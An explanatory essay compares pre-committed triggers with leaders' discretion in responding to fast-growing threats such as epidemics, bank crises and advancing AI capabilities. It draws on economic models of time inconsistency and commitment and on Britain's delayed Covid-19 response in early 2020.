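# Pre-committed triggers or leaders' discretion: how governments respond in time to fast-growing threats

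## Triggers, plans and discretion: what the choice is

When a threat grows quickly, when a government acts can matter as much as what it does. A government can commit in writing to take a particular action once a stated condition is met, or it can leave the decision to whoever is in office at the time. Officials have faced this choice with epidemics, failing banks, floods and mobilising armies. It also arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where several companies have made if-then commitments, which are pledges to adopt stated safeguards or halt if a model shows a stated capability.

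Everyday usage runs several ideas together here, so four terms need exact meanings.

- A *trigger* is a condition, fixed in advance, whose fulfilment starts a stated action. "If the river gauge reads five metres, the city evacuates the riverside" is a trigger. "We will evacuate if the river looks dangerous" is not.
- *Discretion* means that leaders choose whether and when to act after seeing the situation.
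- A *pre-commitment* is an advance promise or law that makes it costly or impossible not to act as stated.
- An *advance plan* consists of actions, powers and resources that a government prepares beforehand, with or without a trigger that starts them.

### Planning and committing are separate choices

A government can have a good plan without having settled in advance when to use it, as South Korea did in early 2020. After a poor response to MERS, another coronavirus, in 2015, the country made 48 reforms to its emergency system, according to *Lessons Learned* (Lythgoe 2021), a commentary for the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy. On 27 January 2020 the government ordered private companies to start making the reagents for coronavirus tests, and by March they were shipping 100,000 kits a day. *Lessons Learned* describes preparation and fast decisions, but no case count that obliged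 ministers to begin. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency three days after the order, so that declaration was not the trigger either.

When the WHO made that declaration on 30 January, only some governments had prepared. Germany already had laboratories that could run the tests at scale, while Britain and France were slow to start testing. The declaration was not strictly a trigger, because each government still chose its own response. But if British law had required mass testing from the day of such a declaration, the requirement would have taken effect on time and Britain would have had too few tests to meet it.

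According to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*, the first part of the British Act assigns duties to prepare at local level, and the second gives central government emergency powers as a last resort. In its guidance, the Scottish Government warns planners not to rely on these powers, because they do not replace planning and investment and there is no guarantee that ministers will use them.

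A trigger can also exist without a pre-commitment, as when a health ministry writes a threshold into its handbook but the minister can ignore it without consequences. The reverse happens when a parliament orders a measure to begin on a fixed date, which is a commitment with no condition attached.

### From automatic to free

Emergency arrangements range from fully automatic to fully discretionary. In a fully automatic arrangement, a measure takes effect when a set condition is met, without anyone's approval. Under full discretion, ministers have no rule, no agreed indicator and no existing legal power, and may have to ask the legislature for a new law before they can act. Most arrangements lie in between, and they differ mainly in what happens if leaders do nothing.

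A rule with an *escape clause* is nearest the automatic end. The clause lets leaders depart from the rule in stated circumstances or if they accept stated consequences, but the rule applies if nobody acts. Under the European Union's fiscal rules, each member state has an endorsed path for its public spending and may leave it in "exceptional circumstances outside the control of the Member State". The procedure set out by the Council of the EU requires the government to make a request, which the Commission analyses before making a recommendation. In 2025 the Commission proposed that states use the clause together to spend more on defence. Spain and 17 other states have since obtained the exemption, according to The Brussels Times' *EU grants Spain budget leeway for defence spending amid growing threats*. That is two-thirds of the Union's members. Spain's exemption lasts up to four years and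 covers at most 1.5% of GDP, and the ordinary rules still govern the rest of its budget. Whether a rule survives its escape clause depends on how hard the clause is to use, and here its use required a request and an outside analysis and was subject to a cap.

*Guided discretion* gives leaders more room, because a public indicator signals when to act but officials may depart from it if they explain why. The standard example is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must build up while lending booms so that they can absorb losses afterwards. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) uses an indicator called the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of private credit to national income is above its long-term trend. National authorities then set the buffer, normally between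 zero and 2.5% of banks' risk-weighted assets. Under the European Systemic Risk Board's *Guidance for setting countercyclical buffer rates* (2014), the indicator does not bind them, but they publish its reading every quarter and tell the public what information they used.

In practice, the guidance seems to have very little influence. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, studied the decisions of European authorities and found that they follow neither the Basel indicator nor the further variables that the European Systemic Risk Board recommends. They also calculated that if authorities had applied the Basel guide before the crisis of 2007–2008, Europe's banks would have held enough capital to cover the €240 billion that governments spent on stabilising them. This calculation makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, because the Basel Committee wrote its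 guide in 2010, knowing where the crisis had come from. The way supervisors are funded did influence the buffers, as did a policy of keeping them above zero even in ordinary times. Such a policy avoids the question of timing because the capital is in place before any indicator moves.

A *standing emergency power* leaves leaders more discretion. The legislature grants it in advance, but it has no effect until ministers choose to use it. Under *Part 2 Emergency powers* of Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, the monarch, in practice the government, "may" make emergency regulations if satisfied that certain conditions hold. Parliament's control comes afterwards. Under section 27 of the Act, the regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* adds that they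 lapse after 30 days in any case, so a longer emergency needs repeated approval.

A UK parliamentary committee recorded that the government chose not to use the Act when Covid-19 came. Part of the reason, according to Professor King's evidence to Parliament, was that renewing the powers every month would have been untenable, and that new legislation could do things that sweeping regulations would have done badly, such as supporting a wage scheme for 11 million jobs. So the safeguards against abuse also made the Act less attractive in a long emergency.

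### The arithmetic of delay

If a quantity has a *doubling time* of T days, then after D days it has grown to 2^(D/T) times its starting size. How much a threat grows during a delay therefore depends on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time, so a week's wait that is trivial for one threat can be ruinous for another.

In March 2020, known coronavirus cases in the United States were doubling every three days (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*). At that rate, a government that waits one week faces about 5 times as many cases (2^(7/3)).

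*Lead time*, the time between a decision and when the action takes effect, adds to the wait. Suppose a measure takes two weeks to work and cases double every three days. Cases will multiply by 2^(14/3), or about 25, in those two weeks. To keep cases below a given level, the government therefore has to start the measure by the time they reach about 4% of that level. Ministers must then defend a drastic measure while the threat still looks small.

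The same formula applies to a measure of AI progress, the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, counted in the time a human expert would need. *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a doubling time of roughly four months. At that rate, if a law takes nine months to pass, which is not long for legislation, the task length grows by 2^(9/4), or about 4.8 times, in the meantime.

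The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found nearly the same rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* fitted a curve to data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, and estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with the model Claude Mythos Preview included. The estimate for AISI's own cybersecurity tasks was 4.7 months, which would make the nine-month factor about 3.8. The factor would be only 2.4 with the seven-month doubling time that Anthropic gives for earlier years. Modest differences in T therefore lead to large differences in how much capabilities grow while a government waits.

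The two examples measure different things. Five times as many infections means roughly five times as much illness. Task length measures capability, and harm need not rise in proportion to it. A model that can do tasks nearly five times as long may cause no damage at all, or it may become able to finish an attack it previously could not. AISI says that its results do not show how well these capabilities would work against defended, real-world systems, and that its fitted curve is not a forecast. Anthropic says the growth may flatten, though it thinks this unlikely.

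### Why leaders may act late

People are bad at estimating exponential growth when they guess the result directly. In one experiment, Lammers and colleagues gave every participant the current number of US coronavirus cases and the three-day doubling time, and asked for the number 15 days later. That is five doublings, a 32-fold increase. One group guessed the final figure directly. The other estimated it in five three-day steps, and its final estimates were 173% higher. The stepwise group also supported social distancing and a lockdown more strongly.

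A companion study asked people to estimate the case totals for each of the previous five days. On average, they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their error came from treating the growth as roughly linear, not from complacency about the size of the outbreak.

The participants were Americans recruited online. Ministers have epidemiologists to do the calculations, but it is unclear how much this protects governments from the same error. The review protocol *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that the error occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics. Knowing about it does not seem to help much. In the experiment reported in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, more than 80% of the subjects who estimated case numbers expected other people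 to underestimate them, but the subjects then underestimated the numbers too. Describing the growth by its doubling time, rather than by a daily percentage, reduced the error. A trigger offers a different remedy because its designers can do the extrapolation beforehand, and leaders then only have to check whether the threshold has been passed.

Even a leader who calculates correctly has reasons to wait. Closing shops costs money and reduces goodwill immediately, while the benefit comes later and goes unseen because it is illness that was prevented.

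Elections may strengthen that pull. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined election returns, disaster damage and federal spending for US counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide changes in each year. An increase in disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the vote for the president's party. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet they estimated that $1 of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. Over roughly the same period, the federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

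The $15 is an average over past projects, and the next dollar would probably buy less. The reason for the voters' behaviour is also less obvious than the paper's title suggests. Healy and Malhotra tested whether voters have short memories, and found that spending in the year before an election won about as many votes as spending over three years. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which is evidence against the idea that presidents lose out only because a successor gets the credit. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is for shared purposes, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to individuals.

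A disaster can make voters more willing to pay for prevention, even when it happens elsewhere. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control, including many in counties that stood to gain little. Experts had called California's flood danger a "ticking time bomb" before the storm, with little result. Healy and Malhotra suspect that such attention fades within a few years. If they are right, a legislature can most easily bind its successors to act early next time in the months after a disaster.

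### The case for leaving the decision open

A trigger is useful because nobody has to think on the day, but for the same reason it can go wrong. Its designers can use only the measures they thought of, and those measures can mislead. For example, the credit-to-GDP gap widens when GDP falls as well as when credit grows, so a purely mechanical buffer could require banks to hold more capital in the middle of a recession. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision tells authorities not to follow the indicator in that case. Following it would be a response to a *false alarm*, in which the trigger fires when the response is not needed. The Committee also warns that credit growth can be a *lagging indicator*, one that moves only after the trouble has grown. A rule that released the buffer only once credit shrank could therefore produce a *missed alarm*, in which the trigger fires too late or not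 at all.

Such measures become outdated sooner when technology moves fast. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. The longest task in the test suite takes a human expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. If a government had used this suite for a trigger set at, say, 24 hours, the tests could not have reliably shown whether a model had reached it. Officials with discretion can notice that a test is no longer hard enough and use other evidence, as AISI did when it turned to simulated attacks on whole networks.

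It is easier to hold leaders accountable for a decision they made themselves than for one made by a formula. There is some evidence that voters do so. Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied US elections for president and governor from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punish incumbents for severe weather damage but respond far more strongly to what officials do about it. This finding is more encouraging for democratic accountability than Healy and Malhotra's, though the two are compatible. Voters in both studies judge the response to a disaster that has already struck, which gives leaders good reason to respond well but little reason to act before the damage is visible.

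The strength of the case for discretion depends heavily on how often early action turns out to be a mistake, a trade-off that economists have modelled formally. Lythgoe writes that it is hard to find examples from the pandemic in which acting quickly did damage. But his examples all come from an emergency that proved real, and counting false alarms requires including the outbreaks that came to nothing.

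## What uncertainty about timing does to the choice

A government preparing for a fast-growing threat may not know when it will arrive, how quickly it will grow or what form it will take, and each uncertainty affects the choice differently. Uncertainty about arrival favours a trigger, and uncertainty about speed mostly favours a more sensitive trigger. Only uncertainty about form is a strong argument for leaders' discretion.

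Uncertainty about when a threat will arrive is the easiest to deal with, provided that the trigger is a condition and not a date. A law that expands hospital capacity on 1 January 2030 relies on a forecast that will probably be wrong, whereas a law that expands it when admissions for respiratory illness pass a set number needs no forecast of the date. The second law is still a rule, because, as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, a rule may prescribe either one course in all circumstances or different responses to different circumstances, so long as they are settled beforehand. The drawback is that if the threat takes 20 years to arrive, somebody has to keep collecting the figures and replacing expired stockpiles until then.

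### Where the threshold has to sit

Suppose that harm becomes intolerable when a threat reaches level H. With a lead time of L days and a doubling time of T days, the threat multiplies by 2^(L/T) before the action takes effect, so the trigger must fire by the time the threat reaches

H / 2^(L/T).

With a lead time of 12 days and a doubling time of three days, the threat doubles four times before the action works, so the trigger threshold can be no higher than H/16. The threshold falls to H/64 if the doubling time is two days and rises to H/4 if it is six.

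Early in an outbreak, nobody knows T this precisely. Suppose the designers assume a doubling time of three days and set the trigger at H/16. If cases double every two days instead, they will reach 4H, four times the intolerable level, before the measure takes effect. If they double every six days, the measure takes effect at H/4, and people live under restrictions 12 days earlier than necessary. For most threats worth a trigger, the first mistake is much worse.

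A threshold based on the average doubling time would be too high. If two, three and six days are equally likely, the average is about 3.7 days, which gives a threshold of roughly H/10. But the average growth over the 12 days is (64 + 16 + 4)/3, or 28-fold, so keeping the expected level down to H requires a threshold of H/28. Designers who want to avoid exceeding H in all three cases need H/64. A lagging indicator requires a lower threshold still, because its lag adds to L. With a three-day doubling time, a six-day lag lowers the threshold from H/16 to H/64.

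Designers can also build the growth rate into the trigger. They measure T over the past week or so, multiply the current level by 2^(L/T), and act when the result reaches H. This trigger fires earlier for faster threats, without anyone guessing the speed in advance. But measured growth fluctuates a lot while numbers are small. If cases go from four to eight in three days, the cause may be a dangerous new strain or infections at a single party.

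Federico and Ferrari (2020), in *Taming the Spread of an Epidemic by Lockdown Policies*, modeled a planner who can reduce a randomly fluctuating transmission rate, at a cost, until a vaccine arrives at an unknown date. In their numerical experiments, the best policy let the epidemic run at first, then restricted activity severely, and then eased off. When they made the fluctuations larger, the best lockdown began earlier and lasted longer, to guard against a sudden jump in transmission. In this model, then, not knowing how fast a threat will grow is a poor reason to wait. However, the planner can see the current transmission rate at every moment, which no health ministry can do.

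They also discuss a trigger that fires when the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, passes a set value. They expect the best value to depend on how many people are infected and how many are still susceptible, but they have not proved this. The formula above is consistent with their expectation, since a given growth rate is far more urgent at H/10 than at H/1,000.

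### Low and high triggers in simulation

Svoboda, Tkadlec and colleagues (2020), in *Infection dynamics of COVID-19 virus under lockdown and reopening*, compared low and high triggers in a simulated community of 20,000 people with 56 hospital beds for critical cases. Each person normally meets 15 others a day, and each meeting between an infectious and a susceptible person has a 2% chance of passing on the disease. The community locks down when the number of critical cases exceeds the trigger, and reopens once the number has stayed below it for a set number of days. The low trigger was three critical cases and the high trigger was 12, which would still leave nearly four-fifths of the beds free.

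Even so, a trigger of 12 was often too late. Under a moderate lockdown, which cut daily contacts to six, the community with the high trigger slightly exceeded its bed capacity, while the one with the low trigger stayed safely below it. Most people who were critically ill at the peak had caught the disease before the lockdown began, which is also why making a lockdown stricter did little to lower the peak once it was strict enough to stop the spread. When a severe lockdown cut contacts to 1.25 a day and ended after ten days below the trigger, the low trigger usually eradicated the disease, but the high trigger led to repeated outbreaks and lockdowns.

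Low triggers were generally better, but when the lockdown was moderate and the community reopened quickly, the low trigger led to more days under lockdown than the high one.

The advantage also shrinks when a late response can be harsher than an early one. Svoboda and colleagues compared a gentle lockdown with a low trigger and a severe lockdown with a high trigger, each set to have a 10% chance of exceeding bed capacity in its first wave. The late, severe policy led to far fewer critical cases in total and less time in lockdown. But if a neighbouring community followed the gentle policy, infections kept coming back across the border, even when as few as one contact in 10,000 was with a neighbour.

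These simulations compare triggers only with other triggers, not with a minister who decides on the day. Every simulated outbreak is also of the same dangerous disease, so the simulations leave out almost all the harm that false alarms from a low trigger would do in reality. They are good evidence that a government using a trigger for a known disease should set it low, but they provide no evidence that it should use a trigger in the first place.

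### When the form of the threat is unknown

A trigger based on hospital admissions would miss an attack on the electricity grid, and it would fire years too late for a disease like HIV, which spreads long before it makes people ill. Lowering the threshold does not help if the indicator is wrong.

Preparation that suits many threats is more useful when timing is uncertain. Laboratories, trained staff, cash reserves and legal powers keep much of their value when the threat is unexpected, but somebody then has to decide how to use them. South Korea, for example, ended up using its post-MERS reforms against a different virus.

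Leaders can still settle beforehand how they will choose. In Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy*, the economist Lars Peter Hansen recommends "decision rules", which set out how a choice will depend on the information available when leaders make it. He and his co-authors imagined a policymaker deciding how long to close schools, with three models that differed on how easily children spread the virus. Four decision rules applied to the same models gave four answers, ranging from 10 to 20 weeks. The choice of rule reflects how much weight the policymaker gives to the worst outcomes, and a government could debate that weight before it knows what the threat will be. Hansen says such rules do not automate the decision, so they are closer to guided discretion than to a trigger.

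### Time inconsistency

A better leader might calculate growth correctly and ignore the next election. But Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found a problem with discretion that remains even if leaders know exactly what their actions will do and want only what is best for society.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses exist, though, the best course is to protect them with dams and levees, even though these are expensive. People can foresee this, so they build, and the government then has to protect them. If it could bind itself never to build the levees, nobody would live there or need them. Economists call this *time inconsistency*, because the plan that is best in advance is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

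People first make a decision, x₁, based partly on the policy, π₂, that they expect the government to choose later. Social welfare, S, depends on both. A planner who fixes π₂ in advance considers both its direct effect on S and its effect on x₁. A leader who chooses π₂ later takes x₁ as given and ignores the second effect. The planner and the leader choose the same policy only if people's earlier decisions do not respond to the policy they expect, or if those decisions do not affect welfare.

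Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules, preferably simple ones, so that everyone can see when a leader departs from them. They suggested making the rules slow and difficult to change "in all but emergency situations".

This argument for emergency triggers is weaker than it first appears. The problem arises only where people anticipate government policy, such as builders on a flood plain or banks that expect a rescue. A virus or a river does not react to expected policy. Moreover, the government in the flood example does too much rather than acting too late, so it needs a commitment that restrains it.

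### A commitment that restrains

Moser and Yared (2020), in *Pandemic Lockdown*, applied the idea to Covid-19 with a similar result. In each period of their model, firms first spend money they cannot recover, for example on stock or keeping staff. The government then decides what share of workers to keep at home. Firms then produce, and the spread of the disease depends on how many people went to work.

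Horwich (2021), in *When imposing a pandemic lockdown, promises matter*, illustrates the problem with a pizza shop whose owner must decide whether to renew the lease and buy ingredients. When officials later consider extending the lockdown, they ignore the money the owner has already spent. The owner can predict this, and so spends less. Across the economy, investment is too low and the lockdown is harsher than the one the government would have chosen in advance.

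Moser and Yared estimated the size of the effect using data from the early pandemic in the United States. Output in the first year was 32.0% below its level without a pandemic if the government could commit, and 42.1% below if it could not, so the lack of commitment reduced output by 14.9%. The committed government also had more infections and deaths, which it accepted in return for the higher output.

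The 14.9% is sensitive to the assumptions. It falls to 4.0% if the vaccine arrives after 26 weeks instead of 52, and to 0.6% if transmission outside work is half as high. The result also holds only if the government cares more about workers than about the owners of firms. If the workers owned the firms, the inconsistency would disappear, because the government would count the owners' losses in full.

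In the model, capping the severity of lockdowns solves the problem. A cap helps even when the government will later learn things that nobody could write into the rule, because the most extreme lockdown is never the best one. Florida adopted a similar cap in September 2020, when its governor barred local authorities from limiting restaurants to less than half their capacity. New York instead published seven metrics to guide its reopening.

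Moser and Yared's model assumes a benevolent government and leaves out the political pressures that can make lockdowns too weak, so it cannot show whether a commitment would make a real government start sooner. It does support pairing any trigger for a costly measure with a condition for ending that measure, so that the owner of the pizza shop can plan.

Commitments can also delay action, and critics of the US Federal Reserve argue that this happened in 2021. In September 2020 the Fed said that it expected to keep its interest rate near zero until the economy reached maximum employment and inflation had risen to 2% and was on track to exceed it moderately for some time. The promise was meant to encourage immediate spending, which would work only if people believed that the Fed would hold back later. By December 2021 consumer prices were 7% higher than a year earlier, but the Fed did not raise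 its rate until March 2022, and inflation peaked at 9.1% that June. High inflation alone could not satisfy the guidance while employment was still recovering. Defenders of the Fed reply that its officials expected inflation to fade as supply problems eased, so they might have waited just as long without the guidance. The guidance was also a statement of what the Fed expected to do, and the Fed had said that it would adjust its policy if risks emerged. The episode is therefore a weak test of whether commitments delay action, since the officials' judgement and their earlier promise both gave them reason to wait.

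### Floors, caps and escape clauses

Stronger commitments protect leaders better against temptation but leave them less able to act on information that arrives later. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2003) worked out how to balance the two, using the example of someone who saves too little.

Suppose a person will have to divide her money between spending c and saving k. In advance, she wants to maximise θU(c) + W(k), where θ measures how much she will need the money she spends. She learns θ only when the time comes to choose, perhaps because she falls ill. She then maximises θU(c) + βW(k), where β is less than 1 because she now gives the future less weight. If she gives up all choice in advance, she avoids the temptation to overspend but cannot use what she learns about θ.

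The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under certain conditions that minimum is the only rule, and she can save as much more as she likes. How much freedom she should keep depends on how strong the temptation is compared with the spread of θ. If θ can take only a low or a high value, she should keep some choice as long as β is greater than the low value divided by the high one. For values of 0.8 and 1.2, that ratio is two-thirds, so she should keep some choice if β is 0.8 but commit to a single plan if β is 0.5.

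A minister who keeps the shops open for another week is like a person who spends now instead of saving. By analogy, the best rule for a government that tends to delay is a floor, which requires it to do at least a stated minimum when the condition is met and allows it to do more. The government in Moser and Yared's model is tempted to do too much, so it needs a cap. A legislature therefore has to decide whether its leaders are likely to do too little or too much before it can choose between a floor and a cap.

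Amador and colleagues point out that the trade-off depends on θ being private. If outsiders could observe and verify it, the decision-maker could write it into a contract and avoid the temptation without losing flexibility. A good trigger does this by relying on figures that outsiders can check, as Germany's 2021 lockdown law and the capital triggers for failing banks did. Nobody can write such a contract when the decisive information is a minister's impression of a confidential briefing.

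An escape clause is another compromise. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, cite a 1992 model by Lohmann as an example. In it, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. It can dismiss the banker, but only by accepting a penalty. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker follows a strict policy. After an extreme shock the government would accept the penalty, and the banker, knowing this, gives way. The larger the penalty, the more harm the strict policy must do before the banker relaxes it.

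Escape clauses can also undermine the rule they belong to. If investors expect a government to abandon a fixed exchange rate, they demand higher interest rates. Those higher rates make the fixed exchange rate harder to keep, and the government may then abandon it only because investors expected it to.

Haubrich and Ritter add that a government that keeps its discretion today can still commit tomorrow, but a commitment is hard to undo. In their numerical example, a permanent rule is better than permanent discretion whatever the current state of the economy. But if the government can delay committing, it prefers discretion when the economy has just suffered a large shock, which is 30.1% of the time. Increasing the variance of the shocks by a tenth raises that share to about 35%. When a rule is already in place, greater uncertainty makes the government more reluctant to give it up. If this carries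 over from monetary policy to emergencies, a parliament is unlikely to adopt a trigger in the middle of a crisis, and uncertainty will tend to preserve the existing arrangement.

### The value of waiting to learn

Even unbiased leaders can be justified in delaying an action that cannot be reversed. The economists Arrow and Fisher made this argument in 1974 about developing natural land. According to Hanemann's summary in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), the case for postponing an irreversible development is stronger if information about its consequences will arrive later. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

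Suppose a measure costs 40 that the government cannot recover. There is a 50% chance that the threat is real, and if it is, the measure prevents harm worth 100. Acting now has an expected value of 50 − 40 = 10. If the government waits until it knows whether the threat is real, it spends the 40 only when it needs to, and the expected value is half of 100 − 40, or 30, which is 20 more than acting now.

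Delay makes a measure less effective against a growing threat, and that calculation leaves this out. If waiting reduces the harm the measure can prevent from 100 to 60, the expected value of waiting falls to half of 60 − 40, which is 10, no better than acting now. If waiting reduces it any further, the government should act at once, even though the measure will prove unnecessary half the time.

The harm from waiting while a threat grows may also be irreversible. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy and the benefits lost without it can both be impossible to recover. A government can reopen a school after two weeks, but it cannot bring back the people who died while it waited for better data. In that case, closing the school keeps more options open than waiting does. This suggests low triggers for measures that are easy to undo, and a higher threshold or a human decision for those that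 are hard to undo, such as culling a national herd or launching an attack.

Hanemann also points out the original argument's assumption that the information arrives whatever the government decides. Sometimes it arrives only if the government acts, for example by testing people for a disease. A government that waits without testing then learns very little until the hospitals fill up.

### A worked comparison

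Invented numbers can show how these considerations combine. Suppose timely action against a threat costs 10 in total, and each doubling of the threat before the government acts doubles the cost. Leaders with discretion act two doublings late, at a cost of 40. A trigger catches a share q of threats on time. It misses the others, and the government, having relied on it, responds three doublings late, at a cost of 80. False alarms add an average of 15 per threat. The expected cost of the trigger is therefore

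10q + 80(1 − q) + 15 = 95 − 70q.

This is less than 40 only if q is greater than 55/70, or about 0.79. A trigger that catches nine threats in ten costs 32, which is better than discretion, but one that catches seven in ten costs 46, which is worse.

If the threat in the example doubles every three days, leaders with discretion respond six days late, and a missed alarm makes the response nine days late. The table varies the doubling time but keeps those delays and everything else the same. Its last column assumes leaders can still act before the trigger fires, so a missed alarm does no more harm than discretion would have.

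| Doubling time | Cost of discretion | Cost of a missed alarm | q needed | q needed if leaders can act first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 20 | 28 | trigger always worse | trigger always worse |
| 3 days | 40 | 80 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 2 days | 80 | 226 | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 1 day | 640 | 5,120 | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Against the slowest threat, the trigger cannot do better than leaders' discretion, because even a perfect trigger leads to a loss of 25 once false alarms are included. If leaders rely on the trigger completely, the share of threats it must catch to do better than discretion falls only slightly as growth gets faster, and then rises again. Fast growth makes a leader's delay more harmful, but it makes a missed alarm even more harmful.

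If leaders can act before the trigger fires, the trigger only has to be right often enough for its benefits to outweigh the harm from its false alarms. At a doubling time of one day, it is worth having even if it catches only one threat in 40. This kind of trigger is a floor, as recommended in the savings model. But it requires leaders to stay as watchful as they would be without a trigger, and the Federal Reserve's experience in 2021 gives some reason to doubt that they will.

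## Covid-19 in 2020: Britain's delay and Taiwan's prepared response

When Covid-19 reached Britain in January 2020, the government had a pandemic plan and the legal power to restrict public life, but no rule required ministers to use either at a particular point. Taiwan had no general trigger either, but its leaders acted weeks earlier. The comparison is therefore mainly evidence about preparation. Britain's delay is an example of how discretion can fail when a threat doubles every few days.

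### The 2011 influenza strategy

Britain's plan was the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy, which the Department of Health published in 2011, after the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009. It divided a pandemic into phases and gave indicators for moving between them, such as the first patients in Britain or sustained spread in the community. Those indicators determined how the health service would test and treat people, but none of them triggered restrictions on the public. The planners assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so they concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services running.

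Isolation, quarantine and similar measures had been a standard part of pandemic planning since 2004, according to the UK Government's *Chapter 8 non pharmaceutical interventions*, but the 2009 pandemic did not require them at scale. Nobody had planned to keep the whole population at home. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into Covid-19, called the 2011 pandemic strategy "outdated" and "untested", according to the BBC's *What else did Baroness Hallett say?* (July 2024). In a passage of her first report quoted by UnHerd (2024), she also criticised the lack of attention to lockdown in Britain's assessment of pandemic risk. Lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

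So a trigger alone would not have been enough, because it could not have started restrictions that nobody had designed.

### From the first warning to lockdown

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government in a crisis, first met about the virus on 22 January. Hallett concluded that by the end of that month it "should have been clear that the virus posed a serious and immediate threat" (quoted in the Morning Star). The government then did very little. In *Module 2 Report*, her November 2025 statement on the government's decisions, Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month".

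In February ministers were partly waiting for evidence of how far the virus was spreading. Britain had too little testing and surveillance to provide it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Ministers also believed that the country was ready. According to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes*, the Inquiry found that Matt Hancock, the health secretary, gave Downing Street unjustified assurances that his department was managing the crisis effectively. The chambers' lawyers represented bereaved families at the Inquiry.

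Graham Medley, a senior government science adviser, told the Inquiry it was clear as early as February that the health service would be overwhelmed, according to the BBC's *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*. But between 14 and 24 February, Prime Minister Boris Johnson received no updates about the virus from his staff, openDemocracy reported in *Boris Johnson took no Covid updates during February 2020 half-term break*.

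The advisory system also had delays. Neil Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that on 11 February his group at Imperial College London, which modelled the epidemic, published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die. The government's modelling committee wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups, and did not include any in its consensus statement until after 1 March. An epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 27-fold between those dates.

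Johnson chaired COBR, the government's emergency committee, for the first time on 2 March. According to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), officials advising him doubted that the situation would meet the Civil Contingencies Act's test of urgency. They thought the peak was probably eight weeks away, which left time to pass a new law. A briefing for Johnson called the pandemic a "rising tide event" and warned that using the Act would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip". COBR chose to seek a new law instead of using the Act.

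An urgency test makes sense for a flood or a bombing. When a threat grows exponentially, the test has almost the opposite effect of a trigger, because it discourages officials from using a power while the numbers are still small.

The legislation did not delay the lockdown, however. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act on 25 March, two days after Johnson announced the lockdown, and the Act contained no specific lockdown power. For England, ministers used public health legislation from 1984, which had been available to them throughout.

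Until mid-March the government aimed to slow the virus. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than the earlier estimate, and that hospitals might not cope. On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if they had symptoms, quarantine with their households and keep away from others. It imposed a mandatory lockdown a week later. According to the findings reported in *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025), a lockdown was already unavoidable by the time ministers first considered one.

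During that final week, ministers could not yet tell whether their advice was working. Covid-19 patients typically needed hospital treatment a week or more after infection, so most of those admitted before 23 March had caught the virus before the new advice. Hallett argues that if the government had introduced the same measures earlier, it would have had time to find out whether they were enough.

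Advisers had also underestimated how fast the epidemic was growing. SAGE put the doubling time at five to six days in its minutes of 16 March, but revised it to about three days on 23 March. An epidemic grows roughly 2.4-fold in a week at the first rate and fivefold at the second. Ferguson later estimated that the doubling time in mid-March was between 3.7 and 4.2 days.

It is still unclear how much of the last week's delay was due to ministers. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee that on 16 or 18 March SAGE had recommended a lockdown. The blog julesandjames (2023) disputes this because Vallance had said that the advice changed when the doubling time was corrected, and the minutes date that correction to 23 March. On Vallance's account, ministers waited several days after hearing the advice, whereas the blog's version would mean that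 the scientists were late too. According to Hallett, ministers had "clear and compelling advice" by mid-March.

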